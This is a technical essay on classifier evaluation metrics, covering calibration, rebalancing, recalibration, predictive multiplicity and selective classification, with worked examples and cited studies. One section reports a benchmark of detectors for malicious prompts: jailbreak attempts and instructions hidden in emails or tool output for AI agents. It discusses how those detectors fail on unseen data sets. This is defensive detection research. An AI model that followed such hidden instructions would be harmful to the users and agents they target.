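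A classifier can have a perfect ECE without having learned anything. If 2% of cases are positive and a program gives every case a probability of 0.02, all cases fall into one bin and the ECE is exactly 0. The AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of cases is a tie. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness of calibration as a criterion in *Beyond Accuracy*, and their data contain a milder example. They tested 16 encoders, programs that turn a satellite image into a list of numbers for a simple classifier to use. The one encoder without trained features had an average accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.84 for the others, but its ECE of 0.039 was practically the same as theirs.

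The ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose a classifier gives 100 cases a probability of 0.62, of which 52 are positive, and another 100 cases a probability of 0.68, of which 78 are positive. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.7, the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. If the bin is split at 0.65, each half has a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. Very narrow bins can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. If each case has its own bin, the observed frequency in each bin is always 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every case a probability of 0.7 then has an expected ECE of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

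There is no standard way to choose the bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while other researchers use 15 bins with equal numbers of cases. ECE values from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other metrics need no bins. Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Lower is better for both. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a classifier gives a positive case a probability of 0.01, that case adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging, and at 0.0001 it adds 9.2. With the Brier score, a single case never adds more than 1.

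Both are proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the real probability. For the Brier score, this takes one line to show. If a case is positive with probability q and the classifier states p, the expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q).

The first term on the right is 0 when p = q and positive otherwise, and the classifier has no influence on the second.

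The Brier score of a whole test set splits in a similar way. Group the cases by stated probability, and write p for the stated probability of a group, o for the share of its cases that are positive, and π for the prevalence. Then

Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − π)² + π × (1 − π)

where the averages are over all cases. The first term is called reliability and measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. The second, resolution, measures how far the classifier separates cases into groups with different frequencies. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the prevalence. Log loss has a similar decomposition. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, call the first term calibration error and combine the other two into refinement error, the loss that remains once the probabilities are right.

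| | Classifier A, 0.9 for flagged cases | Classifier A, 0.667 for flagged cases | 0.02 for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0056 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.0013 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0103 | 0.0103 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score | 0.0106 | 0.0093 | 0.0196 |
| Log loss | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.098 |
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.5 |

The program that gives every case 0.02 has a better ECE than the overconfident version of classifier A, but a much worse Brier score and log loss. Neither the Brier score nor log loss measures calibration alone. A classifier with high resolution can have the best Brier score among the candidates and still give probabilities that are too high, so a team that relies on the probabilities should also check the reliability term or the diagram.

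### Training on after the probabilities have peaked

Neural networks usually learn by lowering the log loss on their training cases. Once a network classifies nearly all of these correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. Suppose a two-class network is right on every training case and on 80% of new cases. If it raises its confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 on all cases, the training loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010. On new cases, accuracy stays at 80%, but the loss rises from 0.54 to 0.93 because the network is now much more confident in its wrong predictions.

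Guo and colleagues found this pattern in networks that sort small images into 100 classes. Late in training, a 110-layer network's log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A team that judged the network by accuracy would have kept training even as the probabilities got worse. A similar 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165, while a less accurate five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 0.049. Increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, continued to improve calibration well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes the overconfidence. Still, accuracy rose by two points while the probabilities got worse in the same training run, which is close to Goodhart's law in the strict sense.

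The mechanism also occurs outside classifiers. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined models that reconstruct a scene from images and estimate their own error at each pixel. After training to the optimum of its training loss, the part that produces the confidence was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on new ones.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, recount that a 2021 study found recent image classifiers both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. But when they tested six models on ImageNet, the three from the latest generation were the most accurate and were underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks such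 as ConvNeXt and ResNet were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

The six models differ in design, training data and regularisation, so comparing them cannot show whether pursuing accuracy caused the underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues did not investigate the causes. Their results show that accuracy is a poor guide to calibration, and that the old rule of thumb that neural networks are overconfident no longer always holds.

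### Rebalancing the classes

When positive cases are rare, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 may flag almost none of them. Many teams respond by training on a balanced data set. They may repeat positive cases (oversampling), drop negative ones (undersampling), or create artificial positive cases that resemble real ones, as SMOTE does. Balancing raises recall at the same threshold, and often F1, but it distorts the predicted probabilities.

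Suppose 1% of cases in the real population are positive, but a team trains a classifier on data in which half the cases are positive. The classifier gives a case a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In the balanced data, the odds before looking at the case were 1 to 1, so its features multiplied the odds by 9. In the real population, the odds before looking are 1 to 99. Multiplying these by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, so the probability that the case is positive is 1/12, or about 8.3%, rather than the stated 90%.

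| Probability stated after balanced training | Real probability at a prevalence of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

The distortion multiplies all odds by 99, so it keeps the cases in the same order and does not change the AUROC. A threshold of 0.5 on the distorted scores flags the same cases as a threshold of 0.01 on the real probabilities, so lowering the threshold would have given the same gain in recall without rebalancing or distorting the probabilities. This equivalence is exact only for a classifier that learns the probabilities correctly. In practice, undersampling also discards data, and SMOTE adds synthetic cases.

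Full rebalancing is usually too much even for a team that cares only about F1. If the best attainable F1 is 0.4, the F1-optimal threshold is a real probability of 0.20. After balanced training, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 0.01, so the classifier raises far too many false alarms. To get the best F1, the team would have to raise the threshold to 0.96, which would flag the same cases it could have flagged without rebalancing.

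Simulations agree with the derivation. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, studied logistic regression with oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE. All three methods produced poorly calibrated models that strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer class. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to several machine-learning algorithms. According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which summarises both studies, models without any correction were consistently calibrated as well as or better than models trained on resampled data.

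There is some evidence that resampling can help. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, on deaths after heart surgery, cites work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling raised the apparent discrimination of some machine-learning algorithms, although the models often predicted too many events. Better ranking would be an advantage that lowering the threshold cannot provide, but a team should then check the AUROC on untouched data and correct the probabilities. If resampling improves only the labels at one threshold, moving the threshold can achieve similar gains without harming calibration, as *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* notes.

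### Choosing the checkpoint

During training, teams save copies of a network, called checkpoints, usually after each epoch, or pass through the training data, and keep the one that does best on validation data. Berta and colleagues found that the two parts of the log loss, calibration error and refinement error, reach their lowest points at different times. In their example, an image classifier's calibration error starts to rise while its refinement error is still falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest log loss is a compromise that minimizes neither. In their tests on tabular data, selecting by log loss gave the earliest checkpoint on average, and selecting by accuracy gave a late one.

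They propose ignoring calibration error when choosing the checkpoint and removing it afterwards, by keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation log loss after recalibration. They tested this on 196 tabular data sets with three types of model, using the same metric to choose both the stopping point and the model's settings. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, their method usually gave a lower log loss than choosing by log loss directly. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after recalibrating the final model. The remaining loss presumably lies mostly in refinement, because accuracy depends on a single cut between the classes and so misses differences in how well the models separate the rest of the cases. On smaller data sets, the results were too noisy for clear conclusions.

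Their image experiments count against the idea that choosing by accuracy does harm. They trained each of two networks ten times on each of three data sets. After recalibration, choosing by accuracy gave a slightly lower log loss than choosing by log loss on two of the three data sets, for both networks. The ECE values differed by at most 0.002. On a 100-class problem, for example, the smaller network had a log loss of 1.001 and an ECE of 0.018 when chosen by accuracy, compared with 1.015 and 0.019 when chosen by log loss.

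In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) recorded F1, calibration and one form of stability together. Ahmadian trained image classifiers and chose among their checkpoints by the Brier score plus a penalty for each misclassified image. Without a penalty, the choice depends only on the Brier score, and with a very large one it depends almost entirely on the number of errors. The penalty was not used in training, so any difference comes from the choice of checkpoint. The table shows averages over four ten-class tasks, made harder with less training data, wrong labels or both.

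| Penalty for a wrong label | Macro-F1 | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.194 | 1.230 |
| 0.4 | 0.640 | 0.208 | 1.235 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.225 | 1.246 |
| 50 | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Macro-F1 rose by 0.020 while the ECE rose by 0.054. Retraining with another random seed changed each by about 0.02 to 0.03, so the loss of calibration is easier to distinguish from noise than the gain in macro-F1. Ahmadian treats the pattern as descriptive. In the only formal test, which compared macro-F1 at penalties of 0.4 and 0.9 over eight tasks, the difference of 0.004 was not statistically significant. On a further task with 47 classes, the ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.019, but macro-F1 did not improve.

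The penalty did not consistently reduce stability. Ahmadian measured how much the chosen epoch varied between five random seeds. With a penalty of 0.9 instead of 0, the standard deviation fell from 3.8 to 2.1 epochs on the hardest task, stayed at 1.1 on another and rose from 0.9 to 1.1 on the task with 47 classes.

Choosing by error rate should reduce calibration about as much as using a very large penalty. As the paper explains, a very large penalty amounts to choosing by error rate, and the two methods picked the same checkpoint in about nine out of ten cases. Ahmadian also concludes that choosing by error rate reaches the same macro-F1 without the loss in calibration, which therefore seems mistaken.

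### Recalibration afterwards

One can object that this matters little, because a team can correct the probabilities after training. The simplest common method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, this divides the log odds by T, so T = 2 changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.91 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The team picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on validation data.

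In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013, and finding T took a fraction of a second. The method never changes which class gets the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. Isotonic regression, which uses a rising step function to convert scores into probabilities, reduced the ECE to 0.050. In Hekler and colleagues' tests of newer models, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and brought the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. The most accurate models therefore no longer had a calibration problem on ordinary ImageNet images.

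A theoretical paper, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), compared classifiers tuned for the lowest error with classifiers tuned for the lowest loss. After temperature scaling, the two were calibrated almost equally well. This result fits Berta and colleagues' image experiments and those of Skalak and colleagues, in which recalibration on 1,000 cases removed the damage from choosing classifiers by AUROC.

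The recalibration method has to match the distortion. Temperature scaling changes the slope of the calibration line but not its intercept, so it cannot correct for balanced training, after which a stated 0.5 should become 0.01. Platt scaling can, because it fits both a slope and an intercept. If the team knows the real prevalence, it can also multiply the odds by the right factor, here 1/99.

With two classes, temperature scaling and Platt scaling preserve the ranking, provided the fitted slope is positive. With more classes, temperature scaling can change the confidence ranking. For example, a prediction with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 is more confident than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If the model is underconfident and needs a temperature of 0.5, scaling raises the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.63, reversing their order. Berta and colleagues also note that temperature scaling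 can affect the AUROC when there are more than two classes.

The objection is therefore right when the team has enough labelled cases outside the training set, these cases resemble the ones the classifier will be used on, and the classifier already separates the classes well.

### Where recalibration falls short

A precise calibration curve can require many labelled cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample would need about 20,000 patients to include 200 with the condition. Fitting a single temperature takes far fewer cases, but more flexible methods can worsen calibration when data are scarce. In Guo and colleagues' tests, matrix scaling, which has thousands of parameters when there are 100 classes, raised the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. Some labels also arrive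 late. A hospital that wants to recalibrate a model of ten-year heart risk on complete outcomes has to wait ten years, and by then its patient population may have changed.

If the new cases differ from the ones used for recalibration, the correction may not help or may even make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues assumed that both came from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error after temperature scaling rose under distribution shift for every model it tested. Hekler and colleagues corrected their models on ordinary ImageNet images and then applied them to artificially corrupted ones. For EVA, a recent model, the ECE at the highest level of corruption was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it. Corruption makes models more confident relative to their accuracy, and EVA's underconfidence on ordinary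 images had partly offset this effect until temperature scaling removed it. On two sets of naturally different images, however, recalibration still helped two older models, ResNet and the Vision Transformer.

Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling had almost no effect on ECE under cloud. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear satellite images per data set and then added artificial clouds. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.34. The ECE of the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Artificial clouds only approximate real ones, but the temperature scaling result is plausible because a temperature fitted on clear images contains no information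 about clouds.

A single correction for a whole data set can also leave errors in parts of it. If a model's probabilities are 0.1 too high for men and 0.1 too low for women with the same score, no function of the score alone can correct both. Similarly, in the audit of 3D reconstruction models, a correction with two constants removed most of the overconfidence on each data set as a whole but was not right for individual scenes.

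Finally, recalibration cannot repair a bad ranking. Berta and colleagues prove that refinement error is the lowest loss that any relabelling of a classifier's outputs can reach. In the table for classifier A, correcting the probabilities lowers the reliability term to 0 but leaves resolution at 0.0103. If the scores are pure noise, the best correction is to give every case the base rate, which makes the ECE 0 but leaves the classifier worthless. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore no evidence that a classifier is good unless the team also reports how well it separates the classes.

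### How often studies check calibration

Many researchers do not measure calibration. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own health or satisfaction after events such as knee surgery. Only 24 (35.3%) assessed calibration. Some of the 68 predicted a numerical score, so the share among studies that predicted probabilities may be higher. Of the 19 models with a reported calibration intercept and slope, four had excellent values, which the review defines as an intercept within 0.1 of 0 and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

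Lehmann and colleagues checked a larger collection of 152 papers on general-purpose models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported a calibration metric such as ECE or the Brier score. The word "calibration" appeared often but referred to the sensors. Two widely used benchmark collections in the field also omit calibration. Both this count and the earlier one come from narrow fields, so neither gives a rate for machine learning as a whole. In medicine more broadly, Van Calster and colleagues cite several systematic reviews that found studies assessed calibration far less often than discrimination.

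Standards for good practice can work against calibration. Balch and colleagues rated a study's handling of data as "good" only if the study described, among other things, how it adjusted for class imbalance. Yet they also warn that artificially changing the share of each class may harm calibration. A study that left those shares unchanged, and so avoided this risk, could therefore receive the lower rating of "fair".

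## Stability over time, across data sources and across retraining

F1, AUROC and ECE each describe one classifier on one batch of cases. A company that runs a classifier for two years sees 24 monthly batches, may add customers whose data look different, and will probably retrain the classifier several times. Performance can change from month to month, between customers and after retraining, and each kind of change needs a separate test.

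| What changes | Test | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Train on the past, then test month by month | Slope of the monthly metric; worst month |
| Data source | Leave one source out of training and test on it | Drop from the ordinary test result; spread of the best thresholds |
| Training run | Repeat the training with another random seed | Standard deviation over runs; share of cases whose label changes |

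### The monthly slope and the worst month

To measure a trend, a team can calculate a metric for each month and take the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. The slope between two months is the change in the metric divided by the number of months between them. Suppose F1 is 70%, 69%, 68%, 50% and 66% in five successive months. Six of the ten pairs have a slope of −1 percentage point a month, so the median is −1. A least-squares line through the same values has a slope of −2.7 because the one bad month has more effect on it.

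The Theil–Sen slope therefore better describes the lasting trend, but it does not show the month at 50%. It can be close to 0 even if F1 falls for a year and recovers over the next. A team that would lose customers over a single bad month should also report the worst month.

### Malicious prompts from an unseen data set

Epic's second sepsis model needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases in each of four health systems. A developer can check for this kind of problem before deployment with leave-one-dataset-out testing. With 17 data sets, the developer trains 17 classifiers, each on 16 of the sets, and tests each classifier on the set left out of its training. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the data sets and splits them at random, so the test cases come from the same sources as the training cases.

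*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares the two procedures on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Such prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to talk a language model out of its safety rules, and instructions that an attacker hides in an email for an AI agent to read. The benchmark has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Each classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations as the model processes the prompt.

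| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with the data set left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the share of pairs in which a benign prompt scored higher than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the second AUROC pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, which may not be on the same scale. But the ranking was also poor within some data sets. Six of the 17 data sets contain both malicious and benign prompts, and their individual AUROCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

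For six data sets with an official test set, Fomin also compared accuracy on that test set with accuracy when the whole data set was left out of training. The difference was only 1.2 percentage points on one data set but 25.4 on another, where accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Results also depended on the language model. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the classifier built on Llama still caught 98.9% of them, while the one built on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

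A likely reason for the drop is that 11 of the 17 data sets are entirely malicious or entirely benign. A classifier that recognises the format of the Enron emails can label them all benign without learning anything about attacks. Fomin showed that this shortcut was available by training a classifier on the same Llama activations to name the data set a prompt came from, which it did correctly 89% of the time. It is less clear how far the detectors relied on the shortcut. In a variant that used more interpretable features, removing the 14 features that looked specific to particular data sets changed the average AUROC by only 0.001, and Fomin does not claim that such features cause the drop. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small data sets more weight, changed accuracy on unseen data sets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

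The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on two data sets to 0.73 on another. Where the best threshold was 0.73, using the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by less than one point. On BIPIA, where the best threshold was 0.01, the default lowered F1 by 17 points. But 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.976. The low threshold there may reflect this prevalence more than bad scores.

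The other data set with a best threshold of 0.01, deepset, differs in that only 37% of its prompts are malicious, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.54. For a calibrated classifier, the best threshold would be half the best F1, or at least 0.27. The scores on deepset must therefore be far too low, and F1 is 8 points lower at the default threshold than at the best one. A company could not correct this for a new customer without labelled prompts from that customer.

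Leave-one-dataset-out results depend on which data sets a benchmark includes. If several come from similar sources, the test is too easy. About a tenth of the prompts in Fomin's benchmark, all benign, appear in more than one of its data sets. The test also uses fixed collections of prompts, so it does not cover attackers who change their methods to get past the classifier.

### Retraining the same classifier

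Most neural networks start from random parameters and go through the training cases in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Researchers commonly train a network with several seeds and report the standard deviation of the metric, but the metric can stay the same while many individual predictions change.

Suppose a team retrains classifier A and gets the same confusion matrix, with 160 true positives, 80 false alarms and 40 misses, so F1, precision and recall are unchanged. The new version may still miss 40 different positive cases and raise its 80 false alarms on different negative ones, which would change 240 predicted labels. This is only 2.4% of the 10,000 cases, but half of the 240 cases that the new version flags are ones the old version did not flag.

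This is the largest change possible at that error rate. When two classifiers give a case different labels, exactly one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree on more cases than the total number of errors they make. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, state the bound as

share of labels that differ ≤ 2 × error rate + ε

where the error rate is that of the original classifier and ε is how much higher the other classifier's error rate may be. Less accurate classifiers therefore leave more room for disagreement.

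Marx and colleagues call it predictive multiplicity when equally good classifiers make conflicting predictions. Their first measure of it, discrepancy, is the largest share of labels that could change if a team replaced its classifier with a single competitor of about the same accuracy. Their second, ambiguity, is the share of cases that at least one such competitor would label differently.

In one example, 100 people have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. Those with exactly one of the features are positive. A linear classifier can label at most 75 people correctly, and four different classifiers reach that maximum, each mislabeling a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree on 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. Nobody gets the same label from all four, so the ambiguity is 100%.

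Marx and colleagues compared classifiers of similar accuracy on COMPAS, a widely studied US data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one gave more than 17% of people a different label. The predictions for 44% of people depended on which such classifier was chosen. Marx and colleagues searched for the classifiers that disagreed most with the best one and counted disagreements on the training data, so ordinary retraining would probably change fewer labels.

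Differences between training runs may also appear only when the data change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on harder images used as stress tests. Similarly, classifiers for eye disease differed noticeably in calibration only on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

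D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, although the models may behave differently in use. A small standard deviation across random seeds on the usual test set is therefore weak evidence of stability, and the calculation is worth repeating on data from another source.

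Newer results on malware are more reassuring about seeds, at least for the trend in F1. Herzog and colleagues trained each classifier with five seeds. The monthly slope of F1 had a range of 0.80 points across methods, while the standard deviation between seeds of the same method averaged 0.08 points. But retraining can change more than the seed. When they later reran the main configurations, three of the classifiers reproduced their earlier results exactly and six did not. The version of the training code used for those six was no longer available.

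*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends two measures of *predictive multiplicity*, discrepancy and ambiguity, from labels to probabilities. It counts the cases whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount between competing models. It also suggests a practical use for ambiguity, which is the share of cases that would go without a prediction if a classifier abstained wherever its competitors disagreed with it.

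### The risk-coverage curve, E-AURC and failure AUROC

In selective classification, a classifier labels the cases it is most confident about and abstains on the rest, which go to people. A neural network's confidence is usually measured by the probability it gives its chosen label, so with two classes, cases with a probability near 0.5 are among the first it refers.

The share of cases the classifier labels itself is its coverage, and the error rate among these is its selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every coverage. If the confidence ranking is good, the errors are near the bottom, and accepting fewer predictions lowers the risk. The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverages:

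AURC = (1/n) × sum over k from 1 to n of (errors among the k most confident predictions / k)

Even an ideal ranking, which puts every error last, has an AURC above 0 if there are any errors. E-AURC subtracts this unavoidable part:

E-AURC = AURC − AURC of the ideal ranking

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and one is wrong. The table shows how the result depends on where the error is in the confidence ranking.

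| Position of the error | Error rate among the 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 most confident predictions | AURC | E-AURC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th (least confident) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.20 | 0.040 | 0 | 1 |
| 4th | 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.25 |
| 1st (most confident) | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.457 | 0.417 | 0 |

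Moving the error from fifth place to fourth raises E-AURC by 0.05, while moving it from second to first raises it by 0.20. Confident errors count for more because the classifier still accepts them, without human review, when it refers nearly everything else.

Failure AUROC, in the last column, is the probability that a random wrong prediction has lower confidence than a random correct one. Ordinary AUROC instead compares positive with negative cases. A failure AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not help find errors. Each step up the ranking lowers the failure AUROC by the same 0.25, so confident errors get no extra weight.

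E-AURC depends on how many errors there are as well as on where they are. Suppose the confidence values are pure noise and the classifier's error rate is e. With many cases, the AURC is then e, while the ideal ranking has an AURC of e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e). The E-AURC is therefore

−(1 − e) × ln(1 − e)

which is 0.049 at an error rate of 5% and 0.095 at 10%. The confidence ranking is equally useless in both cases, but the E-AURC nearly doubles. Failure AUROC does not have this problem and would be 0.5 at either error rate.

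Neither measure captures calibration because both, like the ordinary AUROC, depend only on the order of the values. Conversely, a classifier that assigns the same confidence to every prediction can have an ECE of 0, but that confidence does not help anyone decide which predictions to check.

### Sixteen combinations over 30 months

Herzog and colleagues use these measures in AURORA, their procedure for evaluating classifiers as data change over time. They use "reliability" to mean the quality of the confidence ranking, not calibration. Their main data set, Hypercube, contains 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about one in ten of them malware. They count an app as malware if at least two antivirus programs detect it, and exclude apps that only one detects.

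Each classifier first trained on 67,953 apps from 2021. Each month from January 2022, it classified that month's new apps, received the true labels of 400 apps on which its confidence was low, and trained again. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. The comparison includes ten classifiers and four versions of Transcendent, a system that gives an existing classifier a new confidence score. Transcendent uses conformal prediction, which compares each app with labelled examples and lowers the confidence if the app is unusual for its predicted class. Two of the ten classifiers, HCC and CADE, appear with two confidence scores each, so there are 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score.

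The table shows eight of them. F1 is in percent and E-AURC is multiplied by 100.

| Classifier and confidence score | F1 | E-AURC | Change in F1 from abstaining (points) | F1 slope (points a month) | Failure AUROC, first and last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5 | 5.41 | +0.1 | −0.93 | 0.74, 0.62 |
| HCC, own probability | 39.1 | 5.36 | −13.3 | −1.04 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1 | 7.12 | +4.1 | −1.04 | 0.62, 0.48 |
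| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | 4.53 | −7.4 | −1.23 | 0.72, 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent (five-fold version) | 38.4 | 4.70 | +7.0 | −1.33 | 0.71, 0.61 |
| CADE, own probability | 38.3 | 7.04 | −35.5 | −0.81 | 0.54, 0.59 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3 | 8.20 | +4.2 | −0.81 | 0.56, 0.51 |
| SecSVM | 26.8 | 5.61 | −4.3 | −1.61 | 0.64, 0.62 |

DRMD, a classifier trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest F1 but only the ninth-lowest E-AURC. DeepDrebin, a small and fairly simple neural network, had the lowest E-AURC, but its F1 was five points lower. At the typical error rate in these tests, 8.1%, random confidence scores would give an E-AURC of about 7.8. CADE's distance score, which measures how far an app is from the centres of the known groups of apps, was no better than random. Of the 1% of predictions with the highest confidence by this score, 16.8% were wrong.

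DRMD's confidence ranking is weak mainly at the top. Of its 1% most confident predictions, 13.0% were wrong, a higher error rate than across all its predictions. At the bottom of the ranking, it did as well as DeepDrebin. The 400 least confident predictions of each month contained about 31% of DRMD's errors and 30% of DeepDrebin's, compared with 12% for a random choice. Whether DeepDrebin is the better choice for a security team therefore depends on whether anyone will act on the most confident predictions without checking them.

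No combination had more than a third of its errors among those 400 apps. This is a poor result for a team that wants analysts to catch errors, but it doesn't prove that the 400 labels were a bad choice for retraining. A reviewer of an earlier version of the study, whose report Herzog and colleagues reprint, pointed out that a correctly classified app can still be useful for training, and that many misclassified apps may add nothing new. A comparison with randomly chosen labels would help settle this, but the study did not include one.

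The difference between the leaders is also not evidence that tuning for F1 damaged the confidence ranking. The classifiers differ in design and training, and nobody trained the same classifier with and without pressure to raise F1. A simpler explanation is that F1 depends only on the labels, so a team that selects by F1 learns nothing about the confidence score. For example, HCC's two rows have identical labels and therefore identical F1, but their E-AURC is 5.36 with one confidence score and 7.12 with the other.

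### When abstaining lowers F1

Herzog and colleagues also simulated what happens when a classifier refers its least confident predictions to analysts. At the start of each month, they set a threshold that would have produced an average of 400 referrals a month over the previous six months. They then calculated F1 on the predictions that were not referred. F1 fell for nine of the 16 combinations, although one would expect it to rise.

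The two HCC rows are the clearest case because they combine the same predictions with different confidence scores. The first score is the probability that HCC gives to its chosen label. The second, the pseudo-loss, compares an app with its 1,023 nearest neighbours among the labelled apps and gives low confidence if neighbours with the opposite label are close. Abstaining lowered HCC's F1 by 13.3 points with the probability and raised it by 4.1 points with the pseudo-loss, although the pseudo-loss was worse at locating errors by every measure that covers the whole ranking.

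Referring cases to staff can lower F1 even when it lowers the error rate, because it removes true positives as well as errors. Suppose classifier A refers 100 of its 10,000 cases, and these contain 70 true positives, 25 false alarms and 5 misses. Referral removes 30 of its 120 errors, and the error rate among the remaining cases falls from 1.2% to 0.9%. Those cases contain 90 true positives, 55 false alarms and 35 misses, so F1 falls from 0.727 to 180/270, or 0.667.

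Now suppose the classifier refers 100 cases it labelled negative, including 5 misses. This catches only 5 errors but keeps all 160 true positives, so F1 rises to 320/435, or 0.736. A confidence score can therefore rank errors badly and still raise F1, as long as most of the referred cases were labelled negative.

A fall in F1 on the accepted predictions does not necessarily hurt the user either. In the example, staff would examine the 70 true positives and presumably recognise most of them. Herzog and colleagues note that their figure does not measure the result after analysts review the referred apps. To choose between HCC's two scores, a company would need to know how often its analysts are right and what each review costs.

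The comparison between the two scores also reflects how many apps each one referred, as well as how it ranked them. The pseudo-loss referred 16.2% of apps and HCC's own probability 10.2%, against a target of 400 apps a month, or 11.7% on average. CADE's loss of 35.5 points is likewise weak evidence about its ranking. With its own probability as the confidence score, CADE referred 23.6% of apps on average, and in some months it accepted fewer than 20 predictions, too few for a meaningful F1.

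How the threshold is set can also change which method comes first. With a threshold fixed after the first six months, HCC with the pseudo-loss gained 14.6 points instead of 4.1 and had the highest F1 of all on accepted predictions. But it did so by referring 38% of all apps, nearly three times the workload the team had planned for. One reviewer noticed that an earlier version of the study described monthly updates, while its code kept the threshold fixed. The revised version recalculates the results with monthly updates, and DeepDrebin with Transcendent comes first instead.

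### Thirty months of decline

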